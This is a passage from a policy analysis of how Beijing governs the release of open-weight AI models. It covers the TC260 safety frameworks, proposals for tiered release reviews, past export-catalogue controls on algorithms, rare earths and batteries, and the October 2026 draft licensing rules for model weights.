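The national plans are less specific. In the AI Plus plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to spread AI throughout society, according to CAICT's summary. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the council also promised to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. Releasing model weights for free helps with both aims. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is more ambiguous. It calls for China to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to QOSHE's *The Global Implications of China's 5-Year Plan AI Ambitions*. That goal could justify either giving away China's best models to win users or withholding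 them to keep a lead.

### What the state gains from open models

Cheung and Wang argue that open release suits Beijing because China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. When Chinese labs publish their weights, foreign developers can improve the models on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their processors to them. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can also run the models offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off.

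These domestic benefits do not require a lab to publish its weights, however. A bank needs only its own copy. A lab could license a closed model to Chinese institutions and share the weights privately with Huawei, though it would be much harder to win foreign users that way.

On 16 July, 29 countries signed up in Shanghai as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China wants to help developing countries use AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) points out that the American government's AI action plan also calls for open models, so China would be leaving this influence to the United States if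 its labs stopped releasing theirs. But Homeland Security Newswire warns that an organisation that distributes models can also ration them. Beijing could, for example, offer member countries access to a flagship model that nobody else can download.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

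### The warnings in Framework 2.0

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 together with China's computer emergency response centre. Both answer to the Cyberspace Administration. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

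TC260 warned that if a base model has a security flaw, every model built on it may inherit the flaw. This could affect a lot of software, since developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face. TC260 also warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

For both, TC260 recommended only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. It did not tell developers to withhold anything. Some of its general safeguards would work for open models, such as keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. But the "circuit breakers and one-click control" it suggested for extreme situations would not reach downloaded copies.

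SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's scheme for grading risk. The scheme has five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A developer that publishes weights can judge only the system's intelligence in advance, because the same model could end up in a student's translation tool or in the control room of a power station. A regulator who applied the scheme to open weights would have to assume a worst case or ignore the other two factors.

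Voluntary guidance like this can quickly become binding. TC260 published the first version of the framework in September 2024 and four months later drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks, and it has since issued version 3.0. Experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework, so large developers have had plenty of notice.

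### From warnings to standards and tiers

By mid-2026 Chinese officials were addressing open release more directly. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning commission tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that TC260 began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. In early November the commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines. According to Ding and Anderson, one of its officials said there was now broad agreement about AI's opportunities and risks, and that China intended to build security into the development process. If that happens, labs will have to plan for safety before training, when it is still easy to filter the data.

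Some Chinese scholars want much stricter rules. In research for a state-funded project, Huang Li proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the last criterion would cover nearly every strong coding model, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chen Bing of Nankai University made a more moderate proposal in May 2026, at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division. He would let developers publish basic models after a simple filing, require a security assessment for frontier ones, and keep technology vital to national security mostly closed. The court has not adopted his proposal, but Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, soon brought the idea to a wider public. On 16 July the account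 wrote that China wanted to build an "open-source, all-factor AI ecosystem" with the rest of the world, and by 27 July it was explaining the reasoning behind tiered restrictions. An account this close to the state would probably not promote limits on open models if senior officials had ruled them out.

### What the law already requires before a public launch

Under the Cyberspace Administration's 2023 measures on generative AI, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must already exclude politically sensitive material from the training data and filter prohibited content from the answers, as Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, add that developers must complete registration and review steps before offering a service.

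A national standard with basic safety requirements for these services took effect on 1 November 2025. In its English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so often.

In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules and the first approvals. Those approvals were essentially licences but have since become more like registration, although companies still have to run a long series of tests and submit the results. Most of that work concerns political and social content.

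Publishing weights probably falls outside these duties, because the measures and the standard apply to services, and a developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face is not providing a service. But most large developers also offer their flagship model through an app in China, so it still goes through the review. Another company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded weights has to meet the same requirements, while someone who runs the model privately or abroad does not.

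The review affects the published weights, because developers train some political limits into the model itself. But the tests mostly concern content, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking.

The government can act quickly against a product that worries it. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other bodies issued rules, effective 15 July, on chatbots with human-like personalities. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down the tools that let users create such chatbots, according to ASPI. ByteDance's platform had hosted more than 8 million of them by May 2024. A similar order could stop a lab from publishing its next flagship model.

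### How a release standard could work

A standard for releasing weights could extend the existing review from services to downloadable files. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly, so the drafters have few examples to follow apart from Shanghai AI Lab's framework and the companion by Tse and colleagues. Chen's tiers are a possible starting point, and the last column of the table below is a guess at how a regulator might apply them.

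| Type of technology | Chen's proposal | Possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with a regulator | The developer tests the model, submits the results and publishes |
| Strategic and frontier | Security assessment and export controls | An outside laboratory tests the weights, and the regulator approves, asks for changes or refuses |
| Vital to national security | No open release, or a strictly limited one | The developer gives access only to approved users |

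State-backed institutes such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab could plausibly test the middle tier, since both already work on AI evaluation. They would need the weights and enough computing power to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI risks as relatively immature, both in China and elsewhere, so testers might disagree about the same model.

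The developer could file its own scores before and after fine-tuning, a description of what it removed from the training data, the licence, and a plan for a staged release. A regulator who found the risk too high could block the release of the full weights but allow access through an API, or ask for a version with weaker hacking skills. The hardest part would be setting the limit, for example deciding whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score was low enough after Moonshot's filtering.

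A slow review could also limit openness, even if every model were approved. Moonshot's last major models came out about six months apart. If a review took three months, outsiders would get the weights halfway through a model's time as the flagship. If it took six, as the longest delays did in 2023, they would get the weights just as the model's successor came out.

Rules on reuse would be harder to enforce. A Chinese regulator could make a Chinese company repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning an open model, but could not require this of a developer in Brazil. Most misuse of a Chinese model abroad would fall outside Chinese jurisdiction, so the decision before release matters much more.

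### The dialogue with the United States

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue obliges China to test, delay or refuse an open release.

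The US and China had already backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in a statement they signed on 23 July with 19 other members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, according to The News' *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint thinks this phrase helps governments that want to test and use open models but are hesitant about them. The US or China could also cite it to justify testing models before release.

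Any effect of the dialogue on Chinese releases is speculation for now. The incident channel could matter because of an argument several Chinese experts made to Webster, that American labs are ahead and so will probably be the first to discover if advanced AI is unexpectedly dangerous. Chinese officials may therefore think they have time to stop an open release if they need to.

How much time Beijing has depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Webster put the gap at roughly six months in August. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones in hacking by as little as four months, according to ASPI. Suppose an American lab finds in January that its unreleased model can disable a power grid, and a Chinese lab is four months behind. If Washington tells Beijing at once, Beijing has until May to decide what to do about the Chinese lab's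 weights. If the news comes out in March, Beijing has only two months. Early warning depends on American officials sharing embarrassing and sensitive details with their main rival.

If criminals used a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals, Washington could also use the channel to complain and ask Beijing to hold back the next model. Beijing might agree, or it might treat the request as another attempt to slow China down. In his Shanghai speech, Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and Beijing could cite that position to refuse.

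Analysts at Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, urge Washington to shape Chinese rules on open models while it has the opportunity. They expect Beijing to restrict very capable releases eventually, because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party.

### A divided bureaucracy or a reserve power

The signals may be mixed because different parts of the government want different things. Ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked with leading companies about limits on advanced models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a conflict between Beijing's wish to spread Chinese models and its fear of what the strongest ones can do. At the Shanghai conference, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration each published their own plan for international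 work on AI. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that Beijing is not speaking "with one voice".

The alternative is that Beijing has a single policy of encouraging open release while keeping the power to stop it. Xi's speech is the best evidence for this, because he asked for both openness and control within a few minutes. The 2023 measures also commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", so the combination is not new. Colville thinks open and closed models both have a place in China's national interest. The three July plans are weak evidence of a split, since ministries often publish separate plans and these dealt with different subjects.

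The single policy fits the official texts better, but the term "reserve power" overstates how organised it is. Beijing has not published a level of risk at which it would stop a release. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risks unacceptable, which assumes that somebody assessed them. If the existing reviews mostly cover political content, officials may have allowed K3's release without checking how well it could hack.

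Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open release, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber disaster is a more plausible trigger, especially if foreigners blame it on a Chinese model, as many blamed China for Covid. A laboratory demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Even then, officials could require developers to filter training data instead of banning open release.

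A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people can run the largest models at a dangerous scale and the United States, which can, already has better ones. This argument is reasonable for rival states, but less so for criminals, who can rent hardware.

Policy analysts were already warning in July that Beijing might soon change its rules, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). The hardest case would be a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted one by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS estimated February 2027. If its developer announced a date for releasing the weights, Beijing would have to decide within weeks whether to allow it, probably before TC260 had finished its standard.

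## How China has withheld rare-earth, battery and algorithm technology

Beijing could stop the release of an AI model sooner through export law than through a new safety standard. In the past six years, the Commerce and Science Ministries have used the export catalogue, which dates from 2001, to keep recommendation algorithms, magnet-making and battery chemistry in China. In October 2026 they proposed adding AI models to it.

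In most earlier cases, foreigners could still buy the product but could not get the know-how behind it. API access to a model fits that pattern fairly well, but publishing the weights does not, because it permanently gives away the product and some of the know-how.

### How a company gets a licence

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's *Regulations on Technology Import and Export* (2001), which sort technology into three groups. A company may export technology the catalogue does not list as long as it registers the contract, which takes up to three working days. It needs a licence to export technology on the restricted list, and it may not export technology on the prohibited list.

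CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the December 2023 edition, has 24 prohibited and 110 restricted entries. They include technologies for encryption, satellites, making fireworks and calligraphy paper, and breeding giant pandas. Each entry has "control points" that define which methods or levels of performance it covers.

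Under the Commerce Ministry's (MOFCOM's) *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2009), an exporter applies for a licence to the commerce department of its own province. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both in Hangzhou, would apply to Zhejiang's department, and Moonshot would apply to Beijing's municipal department.

The department sends the file to its science counterpart, which asks experts to review the technology. The two departments have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent valid for three years. Under the Measures, the company may not hold substantive talks with a foreign buyer before it has this letter.

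After signing a contract, the company applies for the actual licence, and officials have another 15 working days to check that the contract is genuine. The two reviews can take nine weeks, plus the time spent negotiating. If the company later wants to change what it exports, it has to apply again.

The reviewers consider whether the export would endanger national security and whether it fits China's trade, science and industrial policies. They also ask whether it would help China sell heavy equipment and high-tech products. A company that licenses a process in order to sell the machines for it therefore has a better case than one that sells the process alone.

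A company that exports restricted technology without a licence can face criminal charges, including smuggling. In less serious cases the ministry can confiscate the income, add a fine of one to five times that income, and revoke the company's right to trade abroad. A lab that gave its weights away could have no income to base a fine on, so the main threat to it would be prosecution or the loss of its trading rights.

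### The separate regime for dual-use goods

China controls items with both civilian and military uses under different laws. *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a report by Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO, compares the two systems.

| | Export catalogue | Dual-use regime |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Foreign Trade Law | Export Control Law |
| What it covers | Listed technologies | Listed goods, technologies and services, plus temporary controls on unlisted ones |
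| What counts as an export | Transfer abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation | Transfer abroad, or supply by a Chinese person or company to a foreign one |
| Who decides | Provincial commerce and science departments | Commerce Ministry in Beijing |
| Time limit | 30 working days, then 15 more after the contract | 45 working days, with no limit in major security cases |
| Main considerations | Security, trade and industrial policy | Security, destination, end user and end use |
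| Length of a licence | One contract | Up to one year, or three for a general licence |
| Fine | One to five times the illegal income | Five to ten times, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan if the sum is small |

A technology that counts as dual-use falls only under the dual-use rules, so it should not need both licences. If Beijing classified models with strong hacking capabilities as dual-use, the ministry, rather than the province, would decide whether they could be released. It would also have to assess the end user, which makes sense for a shipment of magnets but not for a model that anyone can download.

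Beijing enforces the dual-use rules much more visibly. In *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, Han Kun Law Offices (2026) counted 238 published penalty decisions mentioning dual-use items in 2025, up from 99 the year before. In one, Shanghai customs fined a trading company 425,000 yuan for declaring 6.6 tonnes of magnets for export without a licence, even though the company later obtained a licence for similar goods.

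JETRO reports that the authorities do not publish licence applications or penalties under the catalogue. This makes it hard to measure the effect of most listings, and companies cannot easily tell how often officials refuse licences.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the two ministries added "personalized information push service technology" to the restricted list. The restriction covers the main parts of a recommendation system, which learns what each user likes, tracks how those tastes change, and picks videos to match.

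ByteDance could still sell TikTok's brand and American offices, but it now needed a licence to transfer the algorithm that made the app worth buying. Chinese officials could delay the talks by asking for more documents before issuing the letter of intent, and they could still refuse the licence at the end.

YouTube and Facebook also had strong recommendation systems, so China did not dominate the field. But only ByteDance had TikTok's algorithm, so the listing gave Beijing leverage over the sale of that one app. China was withholding the technology, but Americans could still use the app and ByteDance still sold advertising on it.

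The 2020 sale fell through. The listing probably contributed, but American courts also blocked Trump's orders against TikTok, and he lost the election that November. Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

In January 2026 a joint venture led by American and other outside investors took over data protection and content rules for TikTok's American app. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data. After keeping control of the algorithm for more than five years, Beijing accepted a deal that left ByteDance owning it.

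### Rare-earth processing and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. China is much stronger in this industry than it ever was in algorithms. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025) puts China's share at about 69 per cent of world output and 85 per cent of processing capacity. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives a lower figure for refining, about 70 per cent.

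In December 2023 the ministries prohibited the export of technology for making samarium-cobalt, neodymium and cerium magnets. Most of the ban on processing technology was older, though some coverage describes it as new too. The 2008 edition of the catalogue already prohibited exporting methods for separating rare earths from one another and for making their alloys. The 2023 edition extended the ban to the next stage of production, turning the metal into magnets.

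Foreign manufacturers could still buy the metals and the finished magnets, so very little changed for them in the short run. The ban affected companies that wanted to build their own magnet industry with Chinese help. They now had to develop the methods themselves or find them elsewhere.

It is difficult to say how much the ban achieved. China still had most of the world's processing capacity 17 years after the 2008 edition, as Beijing would have hoped, but low Chinese prices also discouraged competitors and may have mattered more than the ban.

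### Battery materials

On 15 July 2025 the ministries added technology for making battery cathodes to the restricted list. The cathode is the positive electrode, and its material largely determines a battery's cost and capacity. The entry covers lithium iron phosphate, a cheap material common in electric cars, and a newer version that also contains manganese. At the time, Chinese companies made nearly all of the world's lithium iron phosphate cathodes.

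*Announcement No. 28* (2025) does not restrict every process for making these materials. A process for lithium iron phosphate needs a licence only if the resulting powder meets three conditions at once:

- a density of at least 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre when pressed at 220 megapascals
- a capacity of at least 160 milliamp-hours per gram
- an efficiency of at least 97 per cent in its first charging cycle

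Suppose two companies want to license their processes to a factory in Europe, and both processes make powders that meet the conditions on capacity and efficiency. If the first company's powder presses to a density of 2.5 and the second's to 2.6, only the second company needs an export licence. The ministries set the thresholds high enough to restrict the best processes while leaving older ones unrestricted.

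They also expanded an existing entry on metals to cover methods for extracting lithium from brine, making lithium metal, and turning spodumene, a lithium ore, into battery chemicals. They revised the rules on recovering gallium, which chipmakers use.

Batteries, cathode powder and lithium chemicals all stayed on sale. A Chinese battery company could still use its best process in a factory abroad, but it would need a licence, because the Regulations count a transfer through investment as an export. This gave Beijing a say in where Chinese companies build advanced plants. Without licence figures, nobody outside the government can tell how many plants the licence requirement has delayed.

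The ministry said that cathode technology was increasingly used in "sensitive areas", according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. In the same revision, it removed three entries on traditional architecture and climate control in buildings to share Chinese building techniques with the world. Beijing can therefore remove controls as well as add them, although foreign rivals did not badly want the technologies it has released.

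The revision took effect the day the ministries published it, as the December 2023 edition had, so an exporter that waits for the final text has no time to complete a transfer under the old rules.

### When Beijing restricted the goods as well

In April 2025 Beijing also began to require export licences, under its dual-use regime, for seven of the 17 rare-earth elements and for magnets made from them. Total rare-earth exports later fell for three consecutive months, then rose by 75 per cent between September and October, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). Delays in issuing licences had been enough to reduce supplies to foreign factories without a general ban on sales.

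On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry went much further, announcing export controls on five more rare earths, processing equipment, industrial diamonds and materials for high-energy batteries. Under the most ambitious rule, a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. A $2,000 component made in Germany would be covered if it contained $2 worth of Chinese rare earths.

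*Announcement No. 62* (2025) covered technology for mining, separating and recycling rare earths and for making magnets, including design drawings, process settings and simulation data. It also covered the people who assemble, repair and upgrade production lines abroad. Beijing was already prepared to treat a data file as a controlled export, which makes a similar rule for model weights easier to imagine.

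A few weeks later Xi and Trump agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. On 7 November China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The 75 per cent rise in exports came before the suspension, so it must have had another cause, such as officials processing licence applications that companies had filed since April.

Beijing extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The trade truce expires the same day. Beijing also postponed the return of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, from late November to 27 January.

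Substantial controls remain. The licensing rules from April 2025 and the ban on supplying the American military still apply. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), describes the latest extension as "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". The suspension never covered the 2023 ban on magnet technology. Beijing has been willing to negotiate over magnet shipments but has not offered to share the technology for making magnets.

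### Meta's purchase of Manus

The closest precedent in AI is the case of Manus, which did not involve the catalogue. Manus makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up, developed the agent and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months of launch. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

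Chinese regulators started reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026 and stopped two of the startup's founders from leaving the country in March. In late April the planning commission ordered the companies to undo the completed purchase. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* describes the order as a ban on foreign investment in Manus, although Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports that the investigation also looked at export controls and technology transfer.

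Beijing's claim over Manus, a Singapore company, depended on where Manus had done its work. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a report that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, while The Decoder says the core team had moved to Singapore. Either way, Manus had developed its original technology in China, and its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities.

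A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning and a way to gain leverage before a summit, because a completed deal is hard to undo. Meta and Manus undid the deal anyway. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported that Manus announced in August that it would be independent again and warned some users that they might lose data.

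China had no dominant position in AI agents, and Meta could build its own or buy another company. As with TikTok, Beijing acted because a foreign buyer was about to take over a particular Chinese technology. It barred Meta from owning Manus but let Manus keep selling its service abroad.

However, Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products. It could remove the software and return the company, but its engineers may have remembered much of what they had learned. The order may mainly affect other founders. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

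### How well AI models fit the pattern

ChinaTalk (2026) describes the catalogue in recent years as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", a list of technologies that give China leverage because other countries rely on them. That description fits rare earths and batteries well, but in the TikTok and Manus cases Beijing was trying to keep a valuable asset from a foreign owner.

The table compares these cases with the two ways of offering an AI model. The last column is a rough judgment.

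| Technology | What China keeps | What foreigners can still get | Can foreigners replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | Ownership of the algorithm | The app and, since 2026, a licence | Yes, with other apps |
| Rare earths | Separation and magnet-making methods | Metals and magnets, some only under licence | Slowly and at high cost |
| Battery cathodes | The best production processes | Batteries and cathode powder | Slowly |
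| Manus | Ownership of the company | The agent service | Yes, with other agents |
| AI model sold through an API | Weights, training data and code | Answers from the model | Yes, mostly with American models |
| Open-weight model | Training data and code | The weights, for good | They do not need to replace the copies they have |

An API customer is in much the same position as a company that buys rare-earth magnets. It pays for each order and depends on the supplier for the next one, and either the supplier or the supplier's government can cut it off at any time. If Beijing treated AI like rare earths, it would want Chinese labs to sell as much API access as possible and keep their model weights in China.

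Even so, selling access to a model through an API exposes more know-how than selling a magnet. A competitor can measure what a magnet contains but can't easily work out how the factory made it. With API access, a competitor can train its own model on the closed model's outputs, a technique called distillation that American companies accuse Chinese labs of using. A government that wanted to protect the know-how behind a closed model would also have to worry about who was using it.

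Published weights are harder to classify. They are a finished product, because anyone with enough hardware can run them immediately, but they are also a means of production, because users can generate as many answers as they like and alter the model for new purposes. In the magnet industry, this would be like giving away a working factory that anyone could copy, but not the drawings for building the next one.

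This weakens the case for treating weights as the most important secret. A lab that publishes its flagship usually keeps the training data and code private, and these help it build a better model. If Beijing mainly wants to stop foreigners from learning how Chinese labs train models, it could restrict training methods and leave the weights alone. It would have to control the weights themselves if it wanted to stop foreigners from using the model's abilities.

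### Why a weights ban would give Beijing less leverage

Export controls on magnets work because factories use magnets up. If a carmaker has three months of magnets in stock when China stops exports, its production line stops in the fourth month. A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it after a similar cutoff, because running the model does not wear out the weights. The company would fall behind only when better models came out that it could not get.

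Beijing also could not suspend and restore a control on model weights as it has done with minerals. It can suspend a rule on rare earths during trade talks, watch what Washington does and restore the rule two months later. If it suspended a rule on weights for two months, labs could publish every model they had ready. Restoring the rule would affect only later models, so Beijing could make that concession only once for each model.

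Foreign users also have alternatives to Chinese AI models. China's rare-earth controls gave it leverage because few other countries could refine the metals in large amounts. In AI, American companies still had the best models in late 2026, and several also published open weights. If Chinese labs withheld their models, many users would switch to an American API or a weaker open model. Switching would inconvenience them, but China's competitors would gain customers that Chinese labs had won through open release.

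China has some leverage over people who need open weights, such as the Japanese and Singaporean developers who build on Qwen and DeepSeek, because the best replacements might be less capable. Their dependence is closer to dependence on Chinese batteries. But most of these developers are in countries that Beijing wants to win over, so cutting them off would put little pressure on Washington.

The licensing procedure is also poorly suited to free downloads. The Regulations define a technology export as a transfer through "trade, investment or economic technological cooperation", in the English translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. To get a licence, the exporter has to submit a signed contract and documents on the legal status of both parties. A lab that uploads weights to Hugging Face usually has no contract with the people who download them and doesn't know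 who they are.

Read literally, some entries already in the catalogue could apply to some large language models. One restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages above a certain quality. Another, numbered as a 2020 addition, restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology", which sounds a lot like one of the skills Moonshot tried to reduce in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Labs nevertheless published models with strong translation and growing hacking skills without export licences, and there is no public record of a penalty. Either officials did not think these entries covered model weights, or they chose not to enforce them.

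## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

While Chinese labs were publishing weights without licences, the Commerce Ministry had started drafting catalogue entries for AI models. The work began in the first half of 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), which cites an article by Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. The ministry's talks with companies reached the press in July. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were consulting AI and chip firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The proposals concerned advanced models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

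Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* notes that officials were discussing graded controls on the strongest models. The grades reportedly ranged from a simple filing, through a security review, to a ban on release, much like the scheme Chen Bing of Nankai University had proposed in May. Under such a scheme, officials would have examined every strong model before its developer could publish the weights.

The draft released on 16 October is milder. A lab would still need a licence to publish the weights of a very large model, but the ministry promises to grant it almost at once. Companies may have argued for this. Yuyuan Tantian quoted Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, who had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and found that the new draft included several of the companies' requests. The lawyers did not name the requests in the remarks that etnet carried,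 so it is unclear whether a ban on release was ever in a written draft.

### What the ministries propose to control

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, proposes 40 additions to the export catalogue. Twelve are for solar panels, five for biomedicine and 23 for AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N, 2026), 17 of the AI technologies would go on the restricted list and six on the prohibited list.

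Many of the AI entries cover things other than model releases, such as computing clusters, voice identification and the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or finer. In answers reprinted by IT之家 (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors said in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), "This is more than routine maintenance." He is clearly right about AI labs, because a licensing rule for weights would be new to them.

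### Three tests for a large model

The main entry for large models restricts their "core technology". This means the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture design, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (FLOP)
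- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading" level, which means the top ten worldwide

ChinaTalk notes that the draft's compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. No Chinese model would have reached it when the draft came out. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

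The parameter test covers much more. On Epoch's list in October, the only Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters were Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8-Max. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a better measure of the Chinese frontier than compute, because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still need relatively little compute to train. A lab could avoid the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the ranking test might still cover it.

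That test is the hardest to apply. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide call volume, safety, training efficiency or "others", as measured by mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms. The ministries do not name an official ranking, and rankings often differ. Call volume has little to do with capability, as some of the most popular Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, are small and cheap. Several Chinese models would meet the test on their OpenRouter traffic alone if officials accepted OpenRouter as a large industry platform.

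Press reports disagree about how the tests combine. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, described restricted models as those that were trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Under that reading, a lab that used no important data could freely export a model of any size. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists models trained on important data separately from models that meet a technical threshold.

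The annex to the announcement supports Shivam's version. JT&N and ChinaTalk, which both worked from the draft text, treat compute, size and rank as alternatives. JT&N adds that the exceptions for important data apply only to the entry on such data and do not exempt a model from the entry on core technology. That limit would be unnecessary if a model had to fall under both entries to need a licence. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need a licence whatever its developer trained it on.

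### Models trained on sensitive data

The draft would require companies to get a licence to export a model trained on "important data" and would ban them from exporting a model trained on "core data". Chinese regulators use "important data" for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. "Core data" is a stricter category for the most sensitive information.

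These rules apply to models of any size, even if the data stays in China. For example, a company that trains a model with 8 billion parameters on restricted power grid records may have to treat the weights as a restricted export if it wants to deliver them to a customer in Malaysia.

The draft makes two exceptions for important data. The first covers data that anyone can legally obtain. The second covers models whose training data is no more than 0.1 per cent important data. It applies only if that data did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If the share is counted in tokens, a training set of 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data.

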